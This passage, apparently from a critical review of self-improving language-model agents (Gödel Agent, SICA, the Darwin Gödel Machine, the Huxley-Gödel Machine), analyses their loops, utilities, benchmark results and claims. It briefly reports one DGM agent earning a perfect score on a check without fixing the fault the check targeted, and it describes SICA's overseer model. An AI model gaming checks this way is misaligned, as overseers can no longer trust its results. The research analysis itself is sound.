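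The Gödel Agent paper also claims to present the first self-referential agent framework based on language models, though STOP had rewritten its own improver a year earlier. Gödel Agent's contribution was to put a task agent and a designer in the same editable program.

Yin and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in July 2025 at ACL, a major computational linguistics conference. Later papers have often repeated its claims unchanged. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) repeats that the restricted version outperforms all baselines, including on GPQA, where its lead is 0.3 points. Yang is more careful, and writes that benchmark gains from Gödel Agent and similar systems don't by themselves establish that the systems are general or that they improve outside the tested tasks.

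### How Gödel Agent does on the five criteria

Gödel Agent meets the criterion of meta-level change. In the Game of 24 runs, GPT-4o rewrote parts of the designer, and later rounds used the new code. The breakdowns on MGSM also confirm that edits to the designer take effect. How often GPT-4o makes useful edits to the designer is unknown, but the criterion doesn't require the new designer to be better.

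Gödel Agent partly meets the persistence criterion. Within a run, each change affects later questions and later rounds. But the patches are lost when the program stops, and the reported runs on each benchmark start from scratch. Saving the final designer and loading it for the next benchmark would be a small change to the program and might justify a better verdict.

Gödel Agent also partly meets the generality criterion, because its gains carried over to test questions it had not used for validation, though these came from the same benchmarks. Yin and colleagues ran the framework on five kinds of task, which shows that the method is flexible, but they started again for each one. They didn't test a finished agent on a different benchmark or with a different model, as Hu and colleagues had done.

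Gödel Agent also partly meets the autonomy criterion. GPT-4o decides when to inspect, test, edit and continue, so it has more control over the process than the model does in STOP or Meta Agent Search. But people still set the goal, chose the benchmarks, capped the number of rounds, suggested techniques and wrote the error handler on which much of the MGSM score depends.

Gödel Agent partly meets the criterion of sustained returns, on weak evidence. Its accuracy on MGSM rose over many rounds, and the finished agent did well on new questions, but its gains levelled off in the Game of 24. Without a frozen designer for comparison or a swap test, there is no evidence that a better designer produced the later gains.

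## April 2025: the Self-Improving Coding Agent edits its own codebase

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) edits its own source code much as it would edit any other software. It changes files on disk and starts the new version afresh, whereas Gödel Agent replaces functions in a running program. Robeyns and colleagues test SICA mainly on software engineering, the skill it needs to rewrite itself. They hoped that as the agent got better at coding, it would write better versions of itself. This focus on coding makes SICA a more natural candidate for recursive self-improvement than a system tuned on mathematics questions.

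### The best agent so far writes the next one

A run begins with one agent written by people. The system runs it on a set of benchmarks and stores the results in an archive. It then tells the best agent so far to look through the archive, identify an improvement to its own codebase and implement it. The edited codebase becomes the next agent, and the cycle repeats.

```python
archive = [test(first_agent)]
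for n in range(15):
    best = max(archive, key=utility)
    new_agent = best.improve_own_code(archive)
    archive.append(test(new_agent))
```

The loop resembles Meta Agent Search's, except that in SICA the same program solves the tasks and writes its successor. A bad version has limited effect because the next round goes back to the best earlier agent. STOP can't go back in this way.

The loop relies on the assumption that the agent with the best benchmark results is also the best designer. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found only a weak link between an agent's score and the progress of its descendants.

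### A utility that also rewards speed and low cost

SICA ranks agents by a utility that combines the benchmark score with cost and time:

$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{cost}}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{time}}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

The score $p_{\text{score}}$ runs from 0 to 1, $p_{\text{cost}}$ is the cost in dollars, and $p_{\text{time}}$ is the time in seconds. The system stops any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves its utility, so work finished before the limit still receives some credit.

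An agent that solves a problem in 120 seconds for \$2 gets a utility of $0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.85$. If it fails after spending the same time and money, it gets 0.35. An agent that fails after 30 seconds and \$0.50 gets 0.46, which is more than the $0.65 / 2 = 0.33$ for an agent that has written a correct solution but is still running at 300 seconds, having spent \$4.

Speed also strongly affects the choice of designer. If the four benchmarks in the main experiment count equally, raising the score on one of them from 17% to 53% adds 0.045 to the utility, the same as saving 54 seconds per problem.

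### What the first agent already contained

Robeyns and colleagues call their starting point "a sophisticated coding agent". Its main agent did no substantive work itself and passed each problem to sub-agents, which it called like tools. It started with three sub-agents, for coding, general problem solving and reasoning. Most ran on the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the reasoning agent used OpenAI's o3-mini. Using sub-agents also kept the main agent's input short, because it saw only the summary each one returned.

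The first agent could open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands, do arithmetic and extract statistics from the archive. The prompt for its coding sub-agent laid out a procedure, from reading the documentation to testing the result and cleaning up.

It also has an overseer, a language model that runs alongside the agent and checks every 30 seconds whether it is stuck, looping or off task. The overseer can send the agent a message or, in serious cases, cancel it. The overseer's prompt also covers self-editing. If the agent tries to test a new tool with its own running code, the overseer must tell it to test a separate copy instead.

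The developers call the same agent "minimal" in their README, which Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent* reproduces, and say it can "just about perform the meta-improvement task". Both descriptions are fair, because the agent had an elaborate system for organising its work but very crude tools for editing code.

### A round of self-editing

The paper includes a log of one round, which took about ten minutes. A sub-agent compared earlier versions, looked at the problems they had done best and worst on, and consulted the reasoning agent. It recommended a tool that summarises changes to files. A second sub-agent wrote the tool, found a mistake in its own test and fixed it. A third tried to check the tool by running the whole agent, but the command failed after two minutes, so it tested the tool separately. The main agent accepted the result.

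The second sub-agent wrote this code with an editing tool that changes only selected lines. The first agent had no such tool, so an earlier round presumably added it. This is direct evidence that SICA's changes affect how it makes later ones, which was the condition Gong and colleagues set for calling it recursive.

The model calls in this log cost roughly \$6. The main run cost about \$7,000, or \$467 per round, so nearly all the money must have been spent on testing.

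### Fifteen rounds

Throughout the main experiment, Robeyns and colleagues used the same 50 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Verified. They added 50 from LiveCodeBench, whose questions resemble those in programming competitions. They also used two benchmarks built from public code repositories, one for editing a file to match a later version and one for finding where the code defines a given symbol, such as a function name.

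The table shows selected rounds, where round 0 is the first agent. The last column applies the utility formula to the published averages, counting the four benchmarks equally and leaving out the timeout penalty, so it is only a rough guide.

| Round | File editing | Symbol location | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Cost per problem | Time per problem | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
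| 0 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.65 | \$1.91 | 130 s | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.64 | \$1.84 | 127 s | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.54 | \$2.70 | 148 s | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.64 | \$2.03 | 129 s | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.61 | \$2.03 | 126 s | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.64 | \$1.58 | 104 s | 0.67 |
| 13 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.61 | \$1.66 | 113 s | 0.63 |
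| 14 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.67 | \$2.20 | 117 s | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.71 | \$1.70 | 115 s | 0.68 |

In the headline result, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. Its scores rose 5 points on symbol location and 6 on LiveCodeBench over the run, with several dips. The symbol location scores were low partly because of faulty questions, some of which refer to libraries that were not installed.

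The agent from round 14 had the best SWE-bench score but probably not the highest utility, because it was slower and more expensive than the agents from rounds 12 and 15. The agent from round 4 may never have served as a designer. It did much better than its predecessor on SWE-bench, but it did worse on LiveCodeBench and cost more.

In round 13 the SWE-bench score fell to 27%. That round's change showed the agent less of the surrounding code when it edits a file, which may have removed something it needed. The system then probably returned to the agent from round 12, which would explain why the score recovered at once.

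### What the noise allows

Robeyns and colleagues report a single run of this experiment, and their notes suggest another could have gone quite differently. Early ideas tended to shape later ones, so a run that started with a poor idea, such as caching open files, often kept producing variations on it. The README lists reducing the variance between runs as future work.

The scores within the run are noisy too. Each SWE-bench problem is either solved or not, so one attempt at each of 50 problems must give a multiple of 2%. But some scores, such as 17% and 53%, are odd numbers, and the paper doesn't explain how Robeyns and colleagues averaged them. They may have made two attempts at each problem or left some problems out.

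Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the same agents repeatedly on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about nine runs. Nine runs are 4,500 attempts, 90 times as many as one pass over 50 problems. Since noise shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, the smallest gain that one pass over 50 problems can reliably detect is about $2 \times \sqrt{90} \approx 19$ points.

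The overall rise of 36 points is nearly twice that. The agent clearly got better at these 50 problems, and the gain doesn't depend on one lucky score, because the average rose from 17.5% over rounds 0 to 3 to 33% over rounds 4 to 8 and 45% over rounds 9 to 15.

The individual steps are much less certain. Only the rises in rounds 9 and 14 exceed 19 points, and both followed unusually low scores. In round 4 the score rose from 22% to 38%, although the only change listed for that round simplified some tests to make the code easier to maintain. Either luck produced most of that rise, or the list is incomplete. The gain on LiveCodeBench could easily be noise.

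No one checked the final agent on fresh problems. The designer could see which of the 50 problems earlier agents had failed, so some of the final agent's tools may work better on those problems than on others.

### Why the first agent scored only 17%

SICA's starting score was very low for the model. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists an official score of 49.0% on the full benchmark for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a few tools. After fifteen rounds, SICA therefore roughly matched an ordinary agent built on the same model, though it worked under tighter limits.

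Robeyns and colleagues attribute the low start mainly to the five-minute timeout. The first agent could change a file only by rewriting the whole file. Suppose a file has 1,000 lines of ten tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and the model writes 50 tokens per second. Changing one line then takes 200 of the 300 seconds. A tool that replaces only the changed line takes about a second.

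The agent found ways to edit faster without being told to, which is a real improvement. But Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early gain came from features that speed up editing and cut costs, which ordinary SWE-bench results reflect less. Giving the first and last agents an hour per problem would show how much of the difference between them remains when they have plenty of time.

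Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop from a stronger starting point, using newer models and the Darwin Gödel Machine's simple starting agent, and the gains were smaller. On 60 SWE-bench problems, the score rose from 40% to 50%. After 360 of the planned 800 tests, the process failed repeatedly because its prompts had grown too long for the model. On Polyglot, the score rose from 20.3% to 25.4%.

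Both gains could be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues report the best agent from each run. The repeated failures are also weak evidence about the original SICA, because Robeyns and colleagues gave it sub-agents partly to keep prompts short.

### Little progress on mathematics and science questions

In a second experiment, Robeyns and colleagues started the loop again with two question-answering benchmarks, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond (a selection of GPQA's hardest questions). Over the following rounds the agent added a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist and several ways of checking its answers, but the gains were marginal.

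At its highest effort setting, o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond, an average of 83%. The whole agent, with o3-mini inside it, averaged 76%. In the logs, the main agent often just handed the question to the reasoning agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added components made o3-mini worse by interrupting a model that could already reason.

They call this saturation, meaning that a scaffold can add little when the model already does well. That is plausible for scores above 83%, but the agent could still have gained about 7 points by returning o3-mini's answer unchanged. Gödel Agent found a similar shortcut when its developers let it call a stronger model. The timeout may explain part of the gap, since high-effort reasoning is slow, but otherwise SICA missed one of the simplest improvements available to it.

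### "Fully self-improving"

Robeyns and colleagues call SICA "fully self-improving", which is accurate in the sense that one program is both task agent and designer and can edit its whole Python codebase. But the script that runs the loop sits outside the agent's directory, and people fixed the utility, the time limit and the choice of benchmarks. SICA can't test promising agents on more problems or choose its designers differently.

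They also believe they are the first to put a full coding agent through a self-improvement loop, and they criticise the three earlier systems on this basis. They rightly say that Meta Agent Search isn't self-improving, since its designer never changes. They add that it edits only one function, in a specially designed language, but the function is written in ordinary Python.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* criticizes Gödel Agent for using special tools to modify small parts of itself and for never being tested on a coding benchmark. The second criticism is correct, but the first understates what the system can do, because those tools can also rewrite the designer. The paper also criticizes STOP for working only on small algorithmic tasks and being unable to take on an arbitrary software project. This is true, but STOP's experiments were better controlled. They included repeated runs and new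 test problems, and SICA's main experiment had neither.

### The hope of compounding gains

Robeyns and colleagues write in the paper's introduction that better coding skills may help in later rounds of self-improvement, "hopefully compounding", but their experiments don't test this. They didn't run the loop with the first agent designing every version, so nobody knows whether it could have written all fifteen just as well.

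We can't settle this from the benchmark scores. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) recommend directly evaluating an agent's later attempts to modify itself.

*RSIFlow* (2026) reports a comparison similar to a swap test, in which successive versions of a designer each modified the same starting agent. On coding tasks, the original version's agent scored 48.3 and a later version's scored 67.9. On question answering, the same two versions' agents scored 44.6 and 44.0. A designer can evidently improve in one area and not in another, and SICA's results can't show whether its designer improved in any area.

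The changes listed from SICA's main run give some reason for doubt. All fourteen concern editing files or finding code. These should make a designer faster, as the log of one round suggests, but Robeyns and colleagues say that a key difficulty was getting the agent to think of new, feasible and interesting changes. None of the fourteen altered how the agent analyses the archive or chooses what to work on, so the run improved the part of the designer's job that was already going fairly well.

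### Verdicts on SICA

SICA meets the criteria of meta-level change and persistence. The best agent so far rewrites the program that designs the changes, and later rounds use the rewritten program, including at least one editing tool that the first agent lacked. Every version stays on disk in its own folder, so people can restart it, give it new tasks or let it write another version.

Robeyns and colleagues did not test generality, since they never ran a finished agent on problems outside its search or with another model. The mathematics and science experiment restarted from the first agent, so it shows how the method does in another domain, not whether the coding gains carry over. Some of the tools would probably carry over badly. For instance, the symbol locator from round 9 parses Python, and Robeyns and colleagues suggest that it may have exploited the fact that most of their benchmarks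 are in Python.

SICA partly meets the autonomy criterion. It proposes, writes, tests and selects its changes without help, for up to an hour at a time. People set the goals and rules, and wrote much of the guidance that keeps the agent on track. The agent helped create the file-editing and symbol-location benchmarks, but only when people prompted it to, and the README lists getting it to build more of its own benchmarks as future work.

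SICA also partly meets the criterion of sustained returns, though the evidence is weak. Its SWE-bench scores kept rising until late in the run, and the total gain was too large to be chance. But the gains were measured in only one run, on the same problems that guided the search, and the starting agent performed far below what its model could do because of a strict time limit.

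## May 2025: the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a branching archive of self-edited agents

In each round, SICA has the best agent so far write the next version, so an agent that scores slightly worse never writes a successor, even if it contains a useful idea. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps every agent that can still edit code and may build on any of them, so its archive branches. Zhang and colleagues took the design from biological evolution and from research on open-ended search, in which a mediocre result can lead to a much better one.

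Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM more thoroughly than Robeyns and colleagues tested SICA, with several controls, some repeated runs, and trials on other models and benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also made bolder claims for their system. They presented the peer-reviewed version of their paper at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference.

### Choosing a parent

Each round begins with a random draw from the archive that favours agents with high scores and few children. An agent's weight in the draw is

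$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can edit code. Its chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive.

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. A childless agent that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.047, so the DGM picks it roughly a tenth as often. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be picked. The DGM excludes only agents with a perfect score.

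Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a "novelty bonus", but it only counts an agent's children and doesn't measure how unusual the agent is. They also describe the archive as holding "interestingly new" agents, but in the experiments the DGM keeps any agent that works.

### From a failed task to a new agent

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, decides what to improve in the parent. It receives the parent's source code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted patch, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. o1 is instructed to explain what went wrong, list possible improvements, pick one and describe it as a GitHub issue. The prompt also includes design advice, such as making tools general enough for any repository and avoiding endless loops.

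The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then edits a copy of its own source code to address the issue, as it would in any other coding task. The edited copy is the new agent.

```python
archive = [test(first_agent)]
for n in range(80):
    parent = draw(archive)               # by score and number of children
    request = diagnose(parent)           # o1 studies a failed task
    child = parent.edit(parent, request)
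    if can_edit_code(child):
        archive.append(test(child))
```

Answers could leak into the requests because o1 sees the private tests. The prompt rules out improvements that suit only one issue or repository, and Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded solutions when they inspected the logs and edits. Still, the SWE-bench tasks used in the search are not new to the final agent.

### Testing on 10, 60 and 200 tasks

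Running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about \$350, so the DGM tests agents in stages and gives more tasks only to those that pass the earlier stages. Each new agent first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two then attempts another 140, for a total of 200. Polyglot has only two stages, and an agent must solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to attempt the next 50.

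The 200 SWE-bench tasks come from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: 153 from the web framework Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx, and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy.

### What the agents can edit

| Agents can edit | People fixed |
|---|---|
| The prompts for solving tasks | The language models |
| The tools, such as the file editor | The step that writes the requests |
| The workflow, such as the number of attempts | The archive and the rule for choosing parents |
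| The code that calls the model and handles long conversations | The benchmarks, test stages and scoring |

In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, the outer loop and the evaluation code are likewise in separate files from the agent and its tools. They kept the outer loop fixed to save money, since a search over search methods could need vastly more computing. They chose o1 to diagnose the agents' failures because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time, but they see no fundamental obstacle to letting agents diagnose their own.

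### Eighty rounds

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about \$22,000. The score rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the rise is far too large to be chance. Luck may have added a few points to the final score, because the DGM selected the best agent by that same score.

Nobody reported the winner's score on the 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks not used in the search. At \$350 per 60 tasks, testing it on them would have cost roughly \$1,750, or 8% of the cost of the run.

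The Polyglot run allows a better check. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225, which includes those 50. If the best agent solved 19 of the 50 both times, it solved 50 of the other 175, nearly all of which were new to it. That is 28.6%, twice the first agent's 14.3% on the same tasks. About 9 points of the 38.0% therefore came from luck or a close fit to the search tasks.

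### Six edits to the winning agent

Only six edits separate the first SWE-bench agent from the winner:

1. The agent tries again if its patch is empty or changes only test files.
2. It can view part of a file.
3. It can replace one passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file.
4. It summarises the conversation when this grows too long for the model.
5. It writes up to three candidate patches, runs tests on each and has a model help choose between them.
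6. It reads its earlier candidates and their test results before it writes the next one.

Zhang and colleagues single out the agent that received the third edit, because many later improvements descend from it. The first agent's file editor could not view or edit part of a file, according to its own description, and the second and third edits added these two features. SICA started with the same limitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet officially scored 49.0% with a few hand-written tools, so much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% recovered ability that the model already had.

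The last two edits improve results partly by using more compute. Writing three patches for every task takes more model calls than writing one, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run.

Two agents in the winner's line of descent, created in rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. SICA always edits the best agent, so it would have abandoned such a branch, at least until the other agents scored lower.

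### A hand-built agent on the same tasks

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent designed by people, solved 102 (51.0%) of the same 200 tasks with the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with the DGM's 100. Its score of 53.0% on all 500 tasks was the highest in April 2025 among open-source agents whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. The similar scores on the two sets suggest that the 200 tasks were not unusually easy.

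Zhang and colleagues fairly call the two agents comparable. The DGM started from a very crude agent and reached the level of a good hand-built one, with people supplying only the loop around it. It did not surpass that level, and they acknowledge that the best closed-source agents were still ahead. On Polyglot, the best DGM agent did far better than Aider, a popular coding agent whose developer tests it on that benchmark.

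### Three controls

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the DGM matter by changing one at a time. In the fixed-designer control, the first agent makes every edit, so one line of the loop becomes `child = first_agent.edit(parent, request)`. The no-archive control keeps only the latest working agent. The greedy control keeps an archive but always picks the agent with the best score, as SICA does.

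| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) | New agents that could edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed designer | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

The last column covers the SWE-bench runs. Without an archive, the system made almost no progress on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, because after a bad edit, every later agent inherited its faults. This is good evidence that a self-editing system needs some way to return to earlier versions of itself.

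The other two controls are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues report few repeats. They ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which fits scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. They report no repeats of the SWE-bench run or of any control. Cost explains this for SWE-bench, where a run of the fixed-designer or no-archive control cost about \$10,000. But a few more Polyglot controls would have been cheap, because testing an agent on 60 tasks costs about \$5, so testing all 80 agents in a run would cost no more than \$400.

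### What the fixed-designer control proves

This control comes closest to testing recursive self-improvement. Both versions use the same o1 requests, the same rule for choosing parents and the same tests, and differ only in which agent makes the edit. In these runs, the agents that edited themselves ended 11 points ahead on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

The share of working agents is the more direct evidence, because it measures how often an edit succeeds rather than how well the resulting agent scores. Out of 80 new agents, about 41 worked in the full DGM and 26 with the fixed designer. That gap would be about 2.4 standard errors if the edits were independent, but they aren't quite, since related agents share code. The fixed designer probably does worse because it must reproduce a whole file to change one line, in all 80 rounds, and a mistake anywhere in the file can break the agent. Designers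 that have inherited the third edit rewrite only the passage they mean to change.

This shows that the DGM's edits can make it better at editing itself, but not that the designers *kept* getting better. A single early repair to the file editor could account for the whole advantage over the fixed designer, which never received it. To check, Zhang and colleagues could have given the fixed designer the improved file editor and rerun the control. If the control had then reached about 50%, the later changes to the designer would have added little.

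The designers in the greedy control could also improve, yet it finished less than a point ahead of the run with a fixed designer on SWE-bench. Self-editing may help only when the search explores widely, as Zhang and colleagues believe, or single runs of this system may routinely differ by ten points.

The controls ran for the same number of rounds as the DGM, but their costs didn't match. The full run cost more than twice as much as the fixed-designer run, probably largely because more of its agents worked well enough to go through full testing. The fixed designer could have run for about 176 rounds on the full run's \$22,000. Zhang and colleagues say its gains tapered off quickly, so the extra rounds might have added little, but they didn't test this.

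The control with a fixed designer only roughly matches Meta Agent Search, although the Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes it as a replica. The designer in Meta Agent Search reads the whole archive and writes each agent from scratch, while the control's designer edits one parent in response to a request.

This control can't replace a swap test, which would have been simple with the archive on disk. Zhang and colleagues could have had the first agent and the winner each carry out the same 50 requests on copies of the same parent, then compared the results.

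### Other models and other benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues froze the best agent from each run and tested it on the other benchmark, and with models that had not attempted the benchmark tasks during that run. The starting scores in the last two rows match those of the main experiments, so those tests presumably used each benchmark's usual model.

| Agent from | Tested on | Model | First agent | Best agent | Gain |
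|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 |

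The SWE-bench agent's improvements transferred well to other models. The gain was larger with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older model the agent was developed on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older model in the first agent (19.0% against 20.0%), which again suggests that the crude tools limited both. The gain with o3-mini is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably real.

The same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly double the starting score and four tasks short of the 30.7% that the DGM reached by searching on Polyglot itself. The agent came from a search on Python repositories, but Polyglot's exercises are in six languages, so most of its gains weren't specific to SWE-bench.

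The Polyglot agent transferred poorly to SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5% against the initial agent's 20.0%, or 49 tasks against 40 if both agents attempted all 200. The standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues count it among the "consistent performance gains across benchmarks", which overstates the evidence for transfer in this direction. They also cite the agent's results with the two Claude models, a gain of about three tasks out of 225, as evidence that improvements generalise across models.

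In another test, the DGM ran on only Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent did about as well on the other five languages as an agent from a run on all six. This shows that the gains weren't specific to one programming language, though all the tasks were the same kind of exercise.

The Polyglot rows also cast doubt on the system's central assumption, that a better coding score means a better designer. In the Polyglot run, o3-mini solved the benchmark tasks but Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits. When run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the final agent scored only 1.3 points higher on the benchmark than the first one. By the paper's own measure, then, 80 rounds had hardly improved the designer, yet the full DGM finished ten points ahead of the version with a fixed designer on the search tasks. Either luck produced much of that lead, or Polyglot scores are a poor measure of how well an agent edits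 itself. Wang and colleagues later reported a mismatch between coding scores and self-editing ability.

Changing the model raised the Polyglot score more than rewriting the agent's code did. The first agent scored 14.2% with o3-mini and 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After 80 rounds of rewriting with o3-mini, the score reached 30.7%.

### "Endless innovation"

The abstract describes the DGM as a significant step along "a path that unfolds into endless innovation", and the introduction describes a hoped-for AI that evolves on a "self-accelerating trajectory". Both phrases are about the future, but they make the experiments seem more significant than the results justify. The experiments covered one domain and 80 rounds, and the best SWE-bench agent was six edits from the first. No finite run can show that innovation is endless. Swap tests on successive designers could detect acceleration, but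 Zhang and colleagues didn't run any.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper is inconsistent about whether an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. The introduction and conclusion call this a key assumption, but the comparison with earlier systems treats it as established, stating that progress on the tasks "directly reflects an increase in self-improvement ability".

Sakana AI, which developed the system with Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, announced it to a general audience without the paper's caution. The announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, says that better results on coding challenges mean the system "has also gotten better at improving itself". It adds that such machines improve more as they receive more computing power, and calls them a concrete step towards systems that "learn and innovate forever". The paper leaves open whether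 a longer run would bring further gains.

"Open-ended" is also a generous description of a search for higher scores on a fixed benchmark. The archive widens the search, but the benchmark still determines what counts as progress. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this when they suggest changing the tasks along with the agents, "as in true open-ended processes".

*Hyperagents*, a later paper by Zhang and colleagues, is more cautious. It describes the DGM's successor, which can also rewrite the step that decides what to improve, and says the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". If that caveat applies to a system with more freedom to change itself and experiments in four domains, it also applies to the DGM.

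### Where the DGM meets the criteria

The DGM **partly meets** the criterion of meta-level change, falling short of SICA. Its agents edit themselves, and the edited versions make later edits, but they don't choose what to change. SICA's agent looks through the archive and makes that choice itself. In the DGM, o1 makes it, using a prompt that no agent can alter, so an agent that became very good at finding its own weaknesses could not use that skill. Zhang and colleagues later called this step a bottleneck on the system's capacity for self-improvement.

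The Darwin Gödel Machine **meets** the persistence criterion. Its archive stores every working agent as source code, any of them can become a parent many rounds later, and the best agents ran unchanged with other models and on other benchmarks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine **partly meets** the generality criterion, and its evidence on tasks of practical importance is better than that of any other system here. The SWE-bench agent kept a clear advantage on a different benchmark and when run with two other models. But all of these tests were coding tasks, and the Polyglot agent's gains mostly failed to carry over.

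Outside coding, the method has done badly without human help. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, the original DGM had a median score of 0.0 both on predicting whether conferences had accepted papers and on designing rewards to train a simulated robot. After people rewrote its request-writing step for these tasks, the medians rose to 0.590 and 0.348. The zero on paper acceptance is partly due to the starting agent's wrong answer format, which the unmodified DGM usually failed to fix. The same error also held back the Meta Agent Search control. Each run covered both tasks and began with that simple agent, so the results show the limits of the method, not of a finished coding agent.

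The DGM **partly meets** the autonomy criterion. It proposes, builds, tests and selects its agents without human help for two weeks at a time, but people chose the benchmarks, set the thresholds and wrote the prompt that describes a good improvement to o1. People also needed to review the results, because in a separate experiment one agent earned a perfect score on a check without fixing the fault that the check was meant to detect.

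The sustained returns criterion is also **partly met**. The gains on SWE-bench built up through a long chain of edits, three Polyglot runs gave similar results, and the improvement on nearly fresh Polyglot tasks was large. The fixed-designer control adds some evidence that earlier edits helped to produce later ones, which is missing for Gödel Agent and SICA. But there was no swap test and each control was run only once, so the results are equally consistent with a designer that improved once and one that kept improving.

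## Does a better coding agent make a better self-improver?

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) both choose designers largely by benchmark score. The reasoning is that editing an agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. If so, a rising SWE-bench score is evidence that the designer is improving. Otherwise, it shows only that the agent solves more problems, an improvement that a fixed designer could also produce.

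Two later projects tested the assumption that a better coding agent is a better self-improver more directly than the original papers did. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (October 2025) checked whether high-scoring agents have the best descendants. Hyperagents (March 2026, revised in November) checked whether designers from late in a run beat the first designer on a new kind of task.

### What the assumption covers

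The DGM gives an agent its own repository and a request written as a GitHub issue, so self-editing looks almost exactly like a SWE-bench task. An agent that can replace one passage in a file instead of rewriting the whole file will do both jobs faster and with fewer mistakes. The DGM's fixed-designer control supports this part of the argument, since agents that edited themselves produced working successors more often than the fixed designer did.

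But a designer also has to work out what limits the current agent and think of a change that would help. A SWE-bench issue already describes the fault, so the benchmark measures skill at carrying out a change much better than skill at choosing one. This matters less for the DGM, where o1 writes the change requests and the agent only carries them out. SICA's agent does both, so assuming that a better coding agent is a better self-improver means assuming that it also gets better at choosing changes.

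*Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) accepts that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying its own code, but points out that getting better at a task like writing poems doesn't have this effect.

The top scorer may also be a poor choice of parent, because some agents are easier to improve than others. An agent that already has all the obvious features may have little left to fix.

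### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes from a group that includes Schmidhuber, who devised the original Gödel machine. It borrows the idea of a clade from the biologist Julian Huxley. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, as mammals are. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the score they expect from the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

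$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $C(a)$ is the final clade of agent $a$, $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves, and the expectation is over the ways the rest of the search could go. An agent that scores badly can still have a high value if it leads to a descendant that scores well.

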